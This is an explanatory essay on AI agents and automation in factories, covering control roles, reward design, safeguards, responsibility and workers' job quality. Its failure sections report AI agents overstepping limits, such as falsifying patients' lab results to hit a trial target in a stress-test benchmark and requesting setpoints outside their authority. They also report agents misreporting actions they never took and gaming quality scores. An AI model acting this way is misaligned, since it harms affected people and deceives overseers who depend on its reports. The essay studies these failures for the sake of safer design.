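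Henkel and colleagues ran their search in September 2025, so their review leaves out a year of rapid progress in AI. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar verdict in a newer overview, *Industrial Agentic AI*. They find that industrial uses are still at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows, and that agents remain limited in core tasks such as controlling a process. They rank agents on five levels. At level 1, the agent retrieves information or runs calculations, and a person sets the goal, selects the main procedures and makes the final decision. At level 2, the agent completes a well-defined task alone within fixed boundaries and needs a person when something unexpected happens. Someone has to set those boundaries, so work above the loop begins at level 2, long before an agent can coordinate a factory.

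Company reports are more optimistic. Zhang cites a project in which Siemens and PepsiCo reported 20 percent higher throughput and 10 to 15 percent lower capital spending after agents helped to reconfigure facilities in simulation. The companies' figures concern changes to a factory's design, not its daily running. Even the company examples reported alongside the World Economic Forum forecast described earlier keep people in the loop.

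People may keep the most general decisions longest. One of the practitioners whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed expects AI to do much of the routine checking that systems are trustworthy, while people still decide what the product should be.

### Dark factories

A dark factory is a plant, or part of one, that operates without people on the shop floor. Some manufacturers have kept pursuing the idea since the failed lights-out plants of the 1980s. At Fanuc, a Japanese robot maker, robots build other robots and can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days. At Philips's shaver plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, robots assemble the shavers, but people have continued to check quality at the end of the line.

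An empty floor doesn't reveal anyone's role, since a technician in a distant control room may be either in or on the loop.

The electronics plant could not run unattended overnight as it stands. Each line runs for an average of only 60 minutes between stops. If the technician went home for an eight-hour night, each line would make about 600 boards and then stand idle, compared with almost 4,200 if she stayed. The average time between stops would have to rise to 76 hours for a 90 percent chance that a given line would run all night, and to more than 600 hours for the same chance that all eight would.

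An engineer works above the loop when deciding beforehand which faults a line may clear by itself overnight and which must stop it. People would also have to load parts in the evening and, in the morning, repair whatever had stopped. If a line builds 4,800 boards in eight hours and each needs 20 capacitors of one type, it uses 96,000 of them, so someone has to load nearly ten reels of 10,000 for the night.

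According to a 2026 review of dark factories, human participation has fallen from 85 to 40 percent. These figures mean little unless we know what they are percentages of. At the electronics plant, if the camera system refers 5 percent of boards to an inspector and a worker solders one connector on every board by hand, people take part in 5 percent of the verdicts but in making 100 percent of the boards. A literature review can compare how researchers describe different kinds of factory, but showing that participation fell would require measuring it the same way, in the same or comparable plants, at both dates. Even then, a count of tasks or working hours would give almost no weight to the production manager, who may spend ten minutes a month on the price of overtime and thereby affect every plan the scheduler makes.

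## What goes wrong when people set only goals and limits?

If the production manager at the electronics plant chooses a bad setting, it affects every plan, and nobody has a regular chance to notice because nobody approves the plans one by one. Control from above the loop can fail because the goal leaves something out, the measure of success stops tracking quality, or automated decisions combine badly. Feedback may also come too late, and managers may no longer know the process well enough to judge the results. Most recent experiments on these failures use simulations or test plants, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does in factories.

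### A goal that leaves something out

Suppose the manager scores the scheduler only on boards made and overtime hours. Cleaning a printer's stencil stops a line for five minutes and reduces output by 50 boards. The score doesn't account for stencils that clog next week, so the scheduler will put off cleaning for as long as its limits allow.

Schedulers that learn by trial and error can have a subtler version of this problem. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) describes a basic reward for job-shop scheduling that deducts points after each decision based on when the schedule so far would finish. The paper calls such rewards myopic because they ignore how a decision affects later flexibility. For example, the scheduler might send a simple order to the only line that can handle large boards, which finishes that order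 sooner but leaves no line for tomorrow's large boards. Engineers can add rewards for useful intermediate steps, but a badly chosen reward can lead to worse schedules.

A learned scheduler can balance several aims if somebody measures them. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) compared learned schedulers with conventional dispatching rules in a simulated coating plant on setup time, deviation from due dates and unfinished products. The learned schedulers generally did better. According to the paper, people supervise real plants but did not supervise the simulated one.

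When people set goals, they can leave out limits as well as aims. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let AI agents change settings on a real air-handling test plant at a Korean research institute. The agents had to raise either the temperature or the dew point, a measure of moisture. They could change only one setpoint in each run, but the researchers did not tell them which one or how far. A separate safety layer checked every command and refused 25 of 61. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint outside the agent's authority. Eleven of those were for the chilled water, and there was a good technical reason for them, since the plant's guidance recommends adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air. Because the researchers withheld the limits on purpose, the refusal rate doesn't predict how often a fully informed agent would break them.

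Limits can also get lost when software translates them. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) tests whether language models can turn plain descriptions of six scheduling problems into working constraint programs. It assesses whether a program models the problem accurately separately from whether it runs. That separation matters because a scheduler can run without errors even if the overtime cap is missing.

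### A measure that stops tracking quality

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) expresses the idea in a simple formula:

score = α × true quality + (1 − α) × spurious feature

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the score matches what people want. The spurious feature earns points without improving the result.

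Suppose an agent adjusts solder paste and oven settings to raise the score from a camera inspection. The cameras can see the joints at the edge of a chip but not the ones underneath, so part of the score reflects how neat the visible joints look. If α is 0.7, the score is 0.7 times quality plus 0.3 times neatness, each measured out of 100. Setting A has a quality of 96 and a neatness of 70, so it scores 88.2. Setting B has a quality of 90 and a neatness of 95, so it scores 91.5. The agent picks B, and the score rises as quality falls. The score was useful because neat joints were usually sound under ordinary settings, but an agent that tries thousands of combinations is more likely to find one where neatness and soundness don't go together.

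*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and others, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can reduce the true reward. By that definition, most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scores from environments with too few restrictions, though the two overlap. Rewarding neat joints is a flaw in the score, which the plant would have to change. If the agent could instead lower the cameras' defect threshold, the plant would have to remove that access.

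*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents exploit such access when they have a performance target to meet. Twelve AI models worked through 40 scenarios in isolated computer environments that imitated workplaces. Each agent had a role, rules and a task linked to a target. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The agent rewrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results, reasoning that the originals might be data entry errors.

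The share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and most models were at 25 percent or above. Seven of the 11 models that broke rules later judged at least 82 percent of their own violations to be unethical, so repeating the rule in the instructions may not be enough. Only five of the 40 scenarios concerned logistics, supply chains or industry, and AI judges scored the runs without human verification. Li and colleagues built the scenarios as a stress test and warn against using the rates to estimate how often agents misbehave at work.

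### Decisions that combine badly

Sensible decisions can combine to produce a bad result even if every goal and measure is sound. Suppose weekly sales of the plant's control unit rise from 100 to 110, and every business in the supply chain keeps one week's demand in stock. The shop orders 120 units, 110 to replace what it sold and 10 to enlarge its stock. The wholesaler follows the same rule and orders 140, the distributor orders 180, and the factory makes 260. A 10 percent rise in sales has more than doubled production for that week, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

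*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) examines this with the Beer Game, a teaching simulation of a supply chain. AI agents played the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Only the retailer could see customer demand, and shipments typically took two weeks. Agents based on a small model, Qwen-3 4B, had average costs 77 percent below those of student teams. But over 30 runs of the same 25-week game, the cost averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847 in the worst run. Orders differed more from run to run further up the chain and later in the game, even when customer demand never changed. Taking a majority vote of 10 or 100 answers for each order did not help, which suggests that the problem was the agents' ordering policy and not just random variation.

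Training each agent separately on its own costs made the chain perform worse than with no training. Training one shared model on the experience of all four roles cut the average cost to 952 and the worst to 1,353. Long and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from the whole system. However, the shared model's training also scored each role on its own costs, so the result is better evidence for pooling experience than for giving everyone a common goal.

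People cause the bullwhip effect too. In another simulation, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found the effect in teams of AI agents, but the agents' orders varied much less than human players' orders. A company that automates ordering may therefore reduce the effect on average but still have an occasional very bad run.

How agents in a factory share information affects which problems they can solve. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements of agents in a simulated factory that puts wooden blocks on plates. Three of the nine tests contained a fault that no machine reported. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the agents still completed the order.

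| Hidden fault | Central coordinator with an agent per machine | Agents that message each other | One agent for the whole factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assembly station has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| One assembly station reports success but places no blocks | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| A conveyor reports a move but the plate stays put | 100% | 50% | 40% |

In the failed runs with defective blocks, the coordinator went back and forth between the assembly and inspection agents for about 17 minutes on average, until time ran out, without trying the other assembly station. Assembling and inspecting were both permitted and reasonable, so someone who had set only the goal and the allowed actions would have found no broken rule. The coordinator did best with the conveyor fault because it had a view of the whole transport network. With ten runs per test and a single AI model, small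 differences such as 40 versus 50 percent mean little.

### Feedback that arrives too late

Someone who reviews results afterwards can limit the damage only from the next review onwards. For a wrong setting, the damage until then is:

extra defective boards = extra defect rate × output × delay

Suppose a line makes 600 boards an hour and a wrong setting makes an extra 2 percent of them defective. The line would make 0.02 × 600 × 1 = 12 extra defective boards between hourly reviews, or 0.02 × 600 × 168 = 2,016 between weekly reviews if it never stops.

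| Time between reviews | One line | All eight lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 96 |
| 8 hours | 96 | 768 |
| 1 day | 288 | 2,304 |
| 1 week | 2,016 | 16,128 |

These figures assume that the setting goes wrong just after a review and that somebody corrects it at the next one. If it goes wrong at a random time, the figures are half as high on average.

An automatic limit can act sooner, but only on defects that the plant detects. The quality engineer's rule stops a line when it scraps 12 boards in an hour. If the line normally scraps 6 boards an hour and the wrong setting adds another 12 with defects that the cameras can see, the line stops after about 40 minutes. If the setting instead caused weak joints under a chip, which the cameras cannot see, those boards would not count towards the limit, and the line could make 2,016 of them before the weekly review.

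Reviewing more often doesn't help much in detecting small changes. The number of defective boards in an hour typically varies by two or three by chance, so 12 extra stand out immediately. A setting that raises the defect rate by only 0.2 percentage points adds 1.2 boards an hour. That excess takes about 37 hours to reach three times the chance variation over the same period, and by then the line has made about 45 extra defective boards.

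Feedback can also be false even when it arrives promptly. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run, an agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. It noticed twice that the setpoint hadn't moved, but attributed this to a fault in the plant. With one model, between 24 and 68 percent of the factual claims in a run lacked support, compared with 4 to 19 percent for another. The temperature or dew point still reached its target range in 12 of the 14 runs, so a good result doesn't prove that the agent's account is true. A manager could instead check the safety layer's own record of commands.

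### Managers who no longer know the process

Someone has to recognise a suspicious result when the report arrives. A production manager who once ran a line might wonder why the camera pass rate jumped the same week the agent changed the solder paste, while one who has only ever read weekly summaries might accept the jump as an improvement. Some managers never had this knowledge, and others can lose it much as operators lose their manual skills.

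The cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* revisits their article in light of later work on dynamics and information. In a plant, the principle means that managers can't choose a good limit without some idea of how the line will respond to it. They can get some of this knowledge from a digital twin or a process engineer, but they still have to recognize when the answers look wrong.

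The closest experiment tested AI agents, not managers. Joo and Kim gave agents nine tasks from their plant's records, each with a plausible mistake to make. In one task, a drying unit's two unscheduled stops looked like a fault, but its own automatic control had caused them. Agents given only the sensors' names, units and status avoided the main mistake in 60.5 percent of trials, compared with 80.2 percent when they also received a description of the equipment and lessons from past incidents. When the lessons were only in a searchable journal, agents used the search tool in just 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. A manager reading a dashboard has little more than sensor names and readings. The experiment can't show how a person would do, but it suggests that writing lessons down is not enough unless they reach whoever judges the results.

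Zhang expects the next generation to have this problem too. Most of the engineers who will govern agent-run factories are still in school, taking courses designed for earlier kinds of automation. Zhang wants those courses to cover AI agents while still teaching the physical fundamentals.

### Why complexity makes these failures worse

Ashby's law of requisite variety explains why a few settings may not be enough. Variety is the number of different states something can have. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a regulator that reacts in the same way to two different disturbances will get two different results. The general form is:

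V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V(E) is the variety of the results, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the regulator's responses. K is the variety absorbed by buffers, such as spare stock. The formula uses logarithms, so subtracting varieties corresponds to dividing the numbers of states. Suppose a line has no buffer, its manager has written ten sets of limits, and any two changeovers under the same set give different results. With 50 products, the line has 2,450 possible changeovers and will produce at least 2,450 ÷ 10 = 245 different results. With five products, it has 20 possible changeovers and the minimum is two.

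In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem about how much error a correction channel can remove. A manager's weekly report is a narrow channel of this kind. If it contains only five numbers, many different faults will look the same in it, and the manager can't correct them differently.

Ashby's law is not an argument against automation, because an automated scheduler can respond differently to each of the 2,450 changeovers. The manager is then the one who lacks variety, with only a few settings to correct many kinds of scheduling mistake. The law also does not show that the results are bad, since all 245 results might be within tolerance. It is most useful where someone can count the disturbances, as with changeovers. *Ashby's law of requisite variety* (Berrisford, 2019) describes many applications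 to the management of institutions as "more art than science".

*Beyond Normal Accidents* recounts that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of how failures combine after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with both interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling, where trouble spreads quickly from one part to the next. Such accidents can be rare, but they are "normal" because they result from how the system works.

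Both properties weaken limits that people set in advance. Suppose the scheduler moves an order from line 3 to line 7 to avoid overtime, while a purchasing agent cuts the stock of a component that only line 7 uses. Each change is within its limits, but nobody wrote a limit for the combination. If the plant keeps hardly any spare stock, line 7 stops before anyone has worked out why the component is running short.

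Perrow considered the interactions in most manufacturing fairly predictable. He also classed it as loosely coupled, because people can usually stop a line and let stock build up. Automation that removes this slack can move a plant closer to his dangerous category. Perrow also accepted that experience and better design can reduce the danger, as in air traffic control.

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined and that some crucial parts appear to be wrong. *Beyond Normal Accidents* calls the theory "unnecessarily pessimistic" and proposes designing for safety at the level of the whole system. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* adds that complexity and coupling don't cause accidents by themselves. A factory can use Perrow's theory to find places where more stock, or one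 fewer shared system, would give people time to respond, but not to calculate a risk.

### What safeguards can and can't do

One common proposal is to simulate changes before releasing them. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) requires every change a language model proposes to pass a simulation before it reaches the machines. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes checking an agent's recovery plan for a process plant against its operating limits and interlocks, the devices that block unsafe actions, with a safe fallback if no plan passes. Köhle and colleagues suggest having agents write a production program and test it in simulation before an engineer approves it. This approval puts a person back in the loop for each release. But a simulation includes only the effects somebody modelled. If it leaves out clogged stencils, a schedule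 that never cleans them will pass.

Hard constraints outside the learning system worked as intended in Joo and Kim's live runs, where every setpoint change went through the safety layer. Such a layer may also be easier to certify. According to Zhang, functional-safety standards assume that engineers can analyse the control logic exhaustively, which is feasible for a short list of checks but not for a large language model.

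Choosing the constraint is harder. In one comparison by Long and colleagues, a spending cap reduced the untrained agents' average cost by 22 percent and their worst cost by 45 percent. In an earlier test with the same model, a budget saved only 3 percent. A loose cap has little effect, while a tight one can prevent a proper response to real demand. One of Joo and Kim's limits allowed the temperature to rise by about 0.5 °C when the task specified 0.6 °C, although the result was still within the target range. Constraints also can't make up for a missing goal, since the scheduler can stay within every limit and still put off cleaning.

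Staged authority, in which an agent gets more freedom as it proves reliable, runs into trouble when the agent changes, as it did with the underwater vehicle. Li and colleagues compared nine AI models with their predecessors and found that four committed violations more often. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the violation rate rose from 6.3 to 21.2 percent. Some of the other changes were small enough to be chance, but a plant that updates its agent can't assume that the new version is reliable enough to keep the old one's permissions.

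An independent quality measure is the most direct protection against a gamed score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the real results of a task separately from the reward. The electronics plant could X-ray one board in 50, chosen at random, and keep the findings out of the agent's score. On average, the X-rays would catch the first hidden defect after the line had made 50 boards with such defects. At 12 such boards an hour, that takes about four hours instead of up to a week. However, X-rays reveal only some kinds of hidden defect, and if the manager starts rewarding the agent for good X-rays, the agent could game those too.

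### Who answers for harm when nobody approved the action?

Suppose 2,016 boards with weak joints leave the plant, and one starts a fire at a customer's factory. An agent chose the oven setting. The production manager had set the goal, the quality engineer had set the scrap limit, and the process engineer had set the permitted temperatures. The plant director had decided on weekly reviews, and a supplier had built the agent. Each can truthfully say they did not choose the setting and the agent broke no rule. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because nobody seems to have had the knowledge and control that blame normally requires.

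The problem is older than AI. In 1980, an oil rig on Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drilled into a salt mine under the lake. The lake drained within seven hours, though nobody died. According to *Normal Accidents*, an encyclopedia article on Perrow's theory, the people running the separate operations understood none of the links between them. Afterwards, each party blamed the others instead of examining the whole system.

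One way to narrow the gap is to identify what people did approve. By choosing weekly reviews, the director accepted that an undetected fault of this size could affect up to 2,016 boards, whether or not he calculated that number. He can answer for that risk even though he did not approve the oven setting. The process engineer can likewise answer for the permitted temperatures.

This reasoning works less well for interactions. In Long and colleagues' simulation, no single order explains a very expensive run. Only someone with authority over the whole supply chain could have prevented it, and a chain of separate companies may have no such person. Within one plant, management can at least appoint someone to answer for how the scheduler, the purchasing agent and the inspection system affect each other.

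Managers can also be blamed unfairly. If a production manager is nominally responsible for thousands of decisions but has only ten minutes a month to review them, the company gets the savings from automation while he takes the blame. He may still owe an explanation, but blaming him seems fair only if he had the information, time and authority to change the limits or suspend the system. Legal liability is separate and may fall on the company whatever its managers knew.

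## Are these roles good for the people who hold them?

Human-centric manufacturing aims to prevent poor jobs, such as that of a manager who takes the blame for decisions he had no time to review. According to the European Commission's *ERA Industrial Technologies Roadmap on Human-Centric Research and Innovation* (2024), a company's technology should improve safety and well-being and leave people their autonomy and control. Its managers should value workers' expertise, develop their skills and allow a healthy balance between work and private life.

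These are aims for research and policy, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a factory meets them. The roadmap's goals include worker empowerment, higher productivity and lower unemployment, but the Commission admits that none of the documents it drew them from gives a precise definition or metrics. *Defining Human-centredness* (Mattsson, Thylén and Stahre, 2026) reviewed 72 papers found by searching for "human-centred" within ten words of "define" or a related word, but 60 of them gave no definition.

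When manufacturers buy technology, they seem to care more about workers' safety than about richer jobs or autonomy. In a survey for the roadmap, 77 manufacturers reported what they had considered when they invested in new technology. Safety, ergonomics or well-being had been considered by 88 percent, and automating tasks and creating efficiency by 82 percent. Only 47 percent had considered making jobs richer, and 40 percent ethical aspects such as workers' autonomy. The questionnaire counted efficiency as a human-centric aspect, so a company that bought a robot purely to save labour could select that answer.

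### Control, good work and a job

Supporters of human-centric manufacturing often combine three claims: people keep control, they have good work, and they keep their jobs. One change to a factory can make some of these true and others false.

Suppose the electronics plant has one inspector on each of its eight lines, who spends about five seconds on every board. The plant then installs a camera system that refers 5 percent of boards to a person, or 240 boards an hour in total. If each referred board takes one minute to inspect, five inspectors can handle them all and be busy 80 percent of the time. Their work has arguably improved, because they still have the final say on every doubtful board and now have time to examine it properly, but the plant needs three fewer inspectors on each shift.

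Conversely, if the plant kept all eight inspectors and had them approve every verdict at the conveyor's pace, nobody would lose a job, but the work would be monotonous and the inspectors would have little real control. Evidence for one claim is therefore not enough to establish the others.

### What the work is like

The best official evidence on working conditions comes from Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, for which the EU agency interviewed 36,644 people face to face in 35 countries. The survey groups workers by occupation and sector, so it gives only indirect evidence of what it is like to work in, on or above a control loop. Machine operators often work in the loop, technicians often supervise it from the "on" position, and managers are the most likely to set goals from above it, but each group includes many people with other roles.

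Field research on particular factories helps to fill the gap. In *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues identify four features of operators' jobs that they expect to affect strain and job satisfaction: control, mental demands, responsibility for production and contact with other people. A job can improve on one and get worse on another. The plant's technician, for example, has more control than an inspector, but she is also responsible for more production and works alone.

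#### In the loop

People in the loop are the most likely to have a machine set their pace. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that industry has the largest share of workers whose pace depends on three or more factors, and the main one is the speed of automatic systems or machines. Plant and machine operators are also among the workers exposed to the most physical risks. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that in a group of occupations that includes them, 33 to 35 percent say work harms their health, compared with 25.5 percent of all workers. But only 6 percent of operators worry about work always or most of the time when off duty.

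How a plant organises production can matter as much to workers as the role they hold. In *Impact of just-in-time on job content, employee attitudes and well-being*, Jackson and Martin followed workers as a manufacturer introduced just-in-time production, which keeps little stock between steps. Workers lost some control over the timing of their work, and the pressure to produce increased. For example, an inspector with a rack for 20 waiting boards can take a short break or spend longer on a difficult board. If the plant removes the rack, she loses much of that control over her time, even though her authority over each board is unchanged.

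#### On the loop

The term "on the loop" covers two quite different jobs, which Wall, Corbett and colleagues call specialist control and operator control in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*. Under specialist control, operators run and watch the machines, and engineers or other specialists deal with problems. Under operator control, operators handle most problems themselves. If line 3's printer goes out of alignment, an operator under specialist control phones maintenance and waits, while one under operator control finds the cause and fixes it. Both supervise the same automation, but only the one under operator control uses and develops much skill.

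That second job can also be better for production. Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, studied a robotics line where a new payment system had led operators to take on more responsibility for managing faults. They compared 101 shifts before the change with 127 after it and found that the line's uptime improved gradually. Operators learning about the faults would produce that pattern, although the new pay may also have made them try harder. The result gives managers a commercial reason to let supervisors intervene, but it doesn't show that the operators were happier.

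Eurofound reports that technicians do better than people in most other occupations on pay, prospects, physical conditions, and a combined measure of skill use and discretion. Their qualifications may explain this as much as their work supervising machines does. A factory could call an operator a "technician" but have her only watch screens and give her few of these benefits.

The physical risks change too. Someone at a screen is further from hot ovens and moving parts, but Eurofound lists technicians among the people most likely to sit for long periods. The technician at the electronics plant faces both risks, since she walks to the machines whenever one stops. Her workload depends mainly on how many lines she has. By the earlier calculation, she is busy 58 percent of the time with eight lines and 94 percent with sixteen, so doubling her lines can turn a varied job into a rush from one stoppage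 to the next.

#### Above the loop

Managers score best overall on the same four aspects of job quality, but Eurofound reports that a quarter of them worry about work always or most of the time when they are not working, about four times the share of machine operators. Fifteen percent say the job often keeps them from giving their families the time they want, though managers are less tired after work than average.

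These figures cover managers of all kinds, including shop managers and heads of departments, so they can't isolate the strain of being responsible for an automated system. They also apply better to a production manager with plenty of authority than to one who is only nominally responsible for a scheduler. They do suggest that moving an operator above the loop might replace physical strain with worry.

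The person above one loop can make decisions that shape somebody else's job. For example, when the production manager sets the price of overtime, the scheduler uses it to decide which worker stays late. In the EU, computer programs monitor the performance of 17 percent of workers to at least some extent, allocate tasks to 16 percent and determine the working hours of 10 percent. About 26 percent of workers say a program decides some part of their work. Only 15 percent of all workers both have such a program and know of a clear procedure for disputing its decisions, so more than four in ten of the people affected don't know of one.

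### Sensing fatigue and adapting the task

A different way to improve a worker's job is to have the machine adapt to her. At the electronics plant, a worker who finishes control units by hand might wear a chest sensor that records her heart rate and movements. Software would estimate how tired she was, and the scheduler would give her a lighter task. A screen would explain the change, and she could accept or refuse it. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* proposes this sequence as four layers, called sense, decide, explain and feedback.

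Sensors can measure signs of physical strain, including muscle activity, skin temperature and small variations in the time between heartbeats. Cameras can track a worker's joints without her wearing any equipment. Software then calculates the angles of her arms, neck and back and converts them into a standard score for injury risk. Mental strain is harder to measure. Brain sensors are sensitive to movement and awkward to wear on a shop floor, while questionnaires interrupt the work and rely on memory. Researchers therefore often use heart rhythm and the skin's electrical conductivity as indirect signs, but neither proves that a person finds her task difficult.

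The survey calls monitoring of physical fatigue mature, but its examples suggest more caution. In a study by Mohapatra and others, a network of wearable sensors predicted several levels of fatigue in 43 workers at a manufacturing site. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers applied a model trained on one demographic group to another. A plant that bought such a system would need to test it on its own workforce, because the system might protect some workers better than others.

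Even a fairly accurate sensor can produce many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 readings come from workers who are too tired. The sensor catches 9 of them but also flags 9 of the other 90, so half of its 18 alerts are wrong. If each alert slows a line that makes 600 boards an hour by a tenth for an hour, the nine false ones reduce output by 540 boards. Managers might raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, but that would also leave more of the tired workers without help.

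Adjusting work to a worker's condition is less developed than sensing that condition. One platform in the survey collects workers' body signals alongside production data, but managers analyse them only afterwards. Some experimental robots adjust their behaviour when the person beside them seems mentally overloaded, but this doesn't change that person's scheduled workload. Scheduling software that allows for fatigue usually assumes a standard curve for all workers, so it doesn't account for someone having slept badly.

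The survey found no documented and validated system in industry that connects live sensing, changes to the schedule and feedback from the worker. It covered only published, peer-reviewed research, with a core of 39 papers, and a company might have such a system without publishing anything about it. For now, manufacturers have no public evidence that such a system makes workers healthier.

### Who is controlling whom?

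When a system adapts work to a person's body, the control loop regulates the worker, much as a temperature control loop regulates an oven. Whether this protects her depends on who chose the target and what the system is designed to maximise.

Suppose a scheduler maximizes output while keeping each worker's fatigue score below 60 out of 100. When a worker's score reaches 60, the scheduler gives her easier work. But when her score is only 40, it gives her more work whenever that would raise output. The limit meant to prevent exhaustion becomes a target, and she loses the easier hours that used to let her recover. To avoid this, the plant could have the scheduler penalize fatigue at every level, or forbid it to add work because a worker seems fresh.

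A supervisor might also use the same record, such as a month of fatigue scores, to decide who gets overtime or whose contract to renew. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* warns that unexplained monitoring can make workers distrust the system because they fear for their privacy and jobs. It treats the ability to override or negotiate a change as essential. It also notes that body signals are sensitive data under strict privacy rules and that regulators class automated monitoring of workers as high-risk.

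An override button helps only if workers feel free to press it. In a Eurofound survey of workers in the EU, 25 percent of women and 21 percent of men said they would be afraid to request better working conditions. A fifth of employees had neither a representative body nor meetings where they could express their views. A worker in that position might accept a faster pace to avoid drawing attention to herself, and the system would record her lack of objection as agreement.

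A plant can get some of the benefit with much less monitoring. The survey describes a system by Menanno and others that used recorded video of one operator to find the movements most likely to cause injury. Giving the tasks that involved those movements to a collaborative robot, which is designed to work beside people, reduced ergonomic stress by 13 percent. The change was permanent and did not require anyone to be filmed all day. It can't adjust when a worker is tired after a bad night's sleep, and a result from one operator may not hold for others, but it provides a baseline that continuous sensing should improve on. A worker could also keep her own readings and decide whether to ask for a change, so that she, not the system, controlled how she worked.

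### Fewer posts, and for whom?

Better roles do little for workers who lose their jobs. A 2026 opinion column in Business Standard argues that factories need fewer people to make judgements than they needed to operate machines. The column gives no figures, but one technician can watch many lines, so supervision should need fewer people.

Suppose each of the plant's eight lines once had its own operator on each of three shifts, making 24 posts. If one technician per shift now supervises all eight lines, three posts remain. The plant may also create work in programming and maintenance, as General Motors did when it automated, but with five such posts it would still have 16 fewer than before. Growth could make up for the loss, but to employ all 24 people as technicians at the same ratio, the plant would need 64 lines and enough customers to buy eight times as many boards.

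#### Retraining

Retraining can determine which operators get the new posts without adding to the number of posts. It can be effective. Schneider Electric reportedly halved the training time of new technicians by giving them glasses that display equipment data and manuals. Many operators may also need less retraining than employers assume. Eurofound reports that 30 percent of EU workers feel they have more skills than their jobs require, while 13 percent say they need more training to do their jobs well.

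However, managers, professionals and clerks receive employer-paid training more often than other groups, and workers aged 55 or over receive less of it than younger workers, according to Eurofound. Eleven percent of employees had asked for training and not received it. If a factory fills its supervisory posts with young engineering graduates, its jobs can improve on average without any of its former operators getting a better one.

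#### Labour shortages

Supporters also point out that many factories struggle to find workers. The European Commission expects an ageing workforce to make hiring harder, and wants companies to use new technology to attract younger people and to retrain their existing staff. A plant that can't fill its operating posts may automate without dismissing anyone, but departures alone may reduce its staff slowly. If 10 percent of the 24 operators leave each year and the plant hires no replacements, about 19 will remain after two years, and it will take about 20 years to get down to three.

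A labour shortage doesn't prove that automation is the right remedy. Eurofound found that occupations with shortages, including various trades, pay slightly better than others but have worse working hours, intensity, physical conditions, and skill use and discretion. Some employers might therefore fill their vacancies by improving the job. The case for automation is stronger for tasks that remain hazardous whatever the pay, such as repeatedly lifting heavy parts. Even then, a plant should report separately how many injuries it prevented and what happened to the people who used to do the lifting.

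#### What the employment evidence shows

Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* draws a reassuring conclusion from the same survey. Technology had created new tasks in their own jobs for 43 percent of workers and removed tasks for 31 percent. These figures don't measure job losses. An inspector may gain two tasks, checking referred boards and labelling images, while three of her colleagues lose their posts. The survey interviewed only people in work, so it would miss anyone who had lost a job to technology and not found another. It also covers the whole economy, where only 3 percent of workers use collaborative robots.

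Only 12 percent of women and 10 percent of men fear losing their jobs, but this rises to 17 percent in elementary occupations, which require the least training. In Beyond 4.0 project research cited by the European Commission, sectors whose companies encouraged learning and gave employees more autonomy had less unemployment and fewer people moving to lower-grade occupations. This supports the case for better-designed jobs, but it may also be easier for successful sectors to offer training and autonomy, so the comparison can't show which caused the other.

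None of these figures measures how many operators keep a job when a factory moves from people in the loop to people on it or above it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same workers before and after the change, including those who leave, and compare them with workers at similar plants that did not automate. They would also need to record pay and hours, because an operator may stay employed only by moving to a lower-paid warehouse job.

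### Who helps to design the work?

Workers can influence these outcomes most before the company has bought the equipment and set the number of jobs. Mattsson and colleagues explain that ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design of interactive systems, calls for users to take part throughout design and development. In the roadmap's survey of 147 manufacturers, 52.4 percent had a scheme for employees to suggest improvements. More than 40 percent significantly involved employees before adopting technology or changing a process, but only about a quarter made much use of direct participation in decisions. Eurofound found that workers' influence over how their workplaces organise work has fallen since 2010, even though they have more training and more chances to use their skills.

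Suggestions from assemblers at General Motors' Hamtramck plant led to almost 300 changes to two Cadillac models. The electronics plant's technicians could help design an automated system in the same way, by having a say in which faults a line may clear by itself, how many lines one person watches and what the company may do with fatigue scores. Some of this redesign may be possible after installation, since operators on the robotics line that Wall and colleagues studied took on fault management once the payment system encouraged them to.

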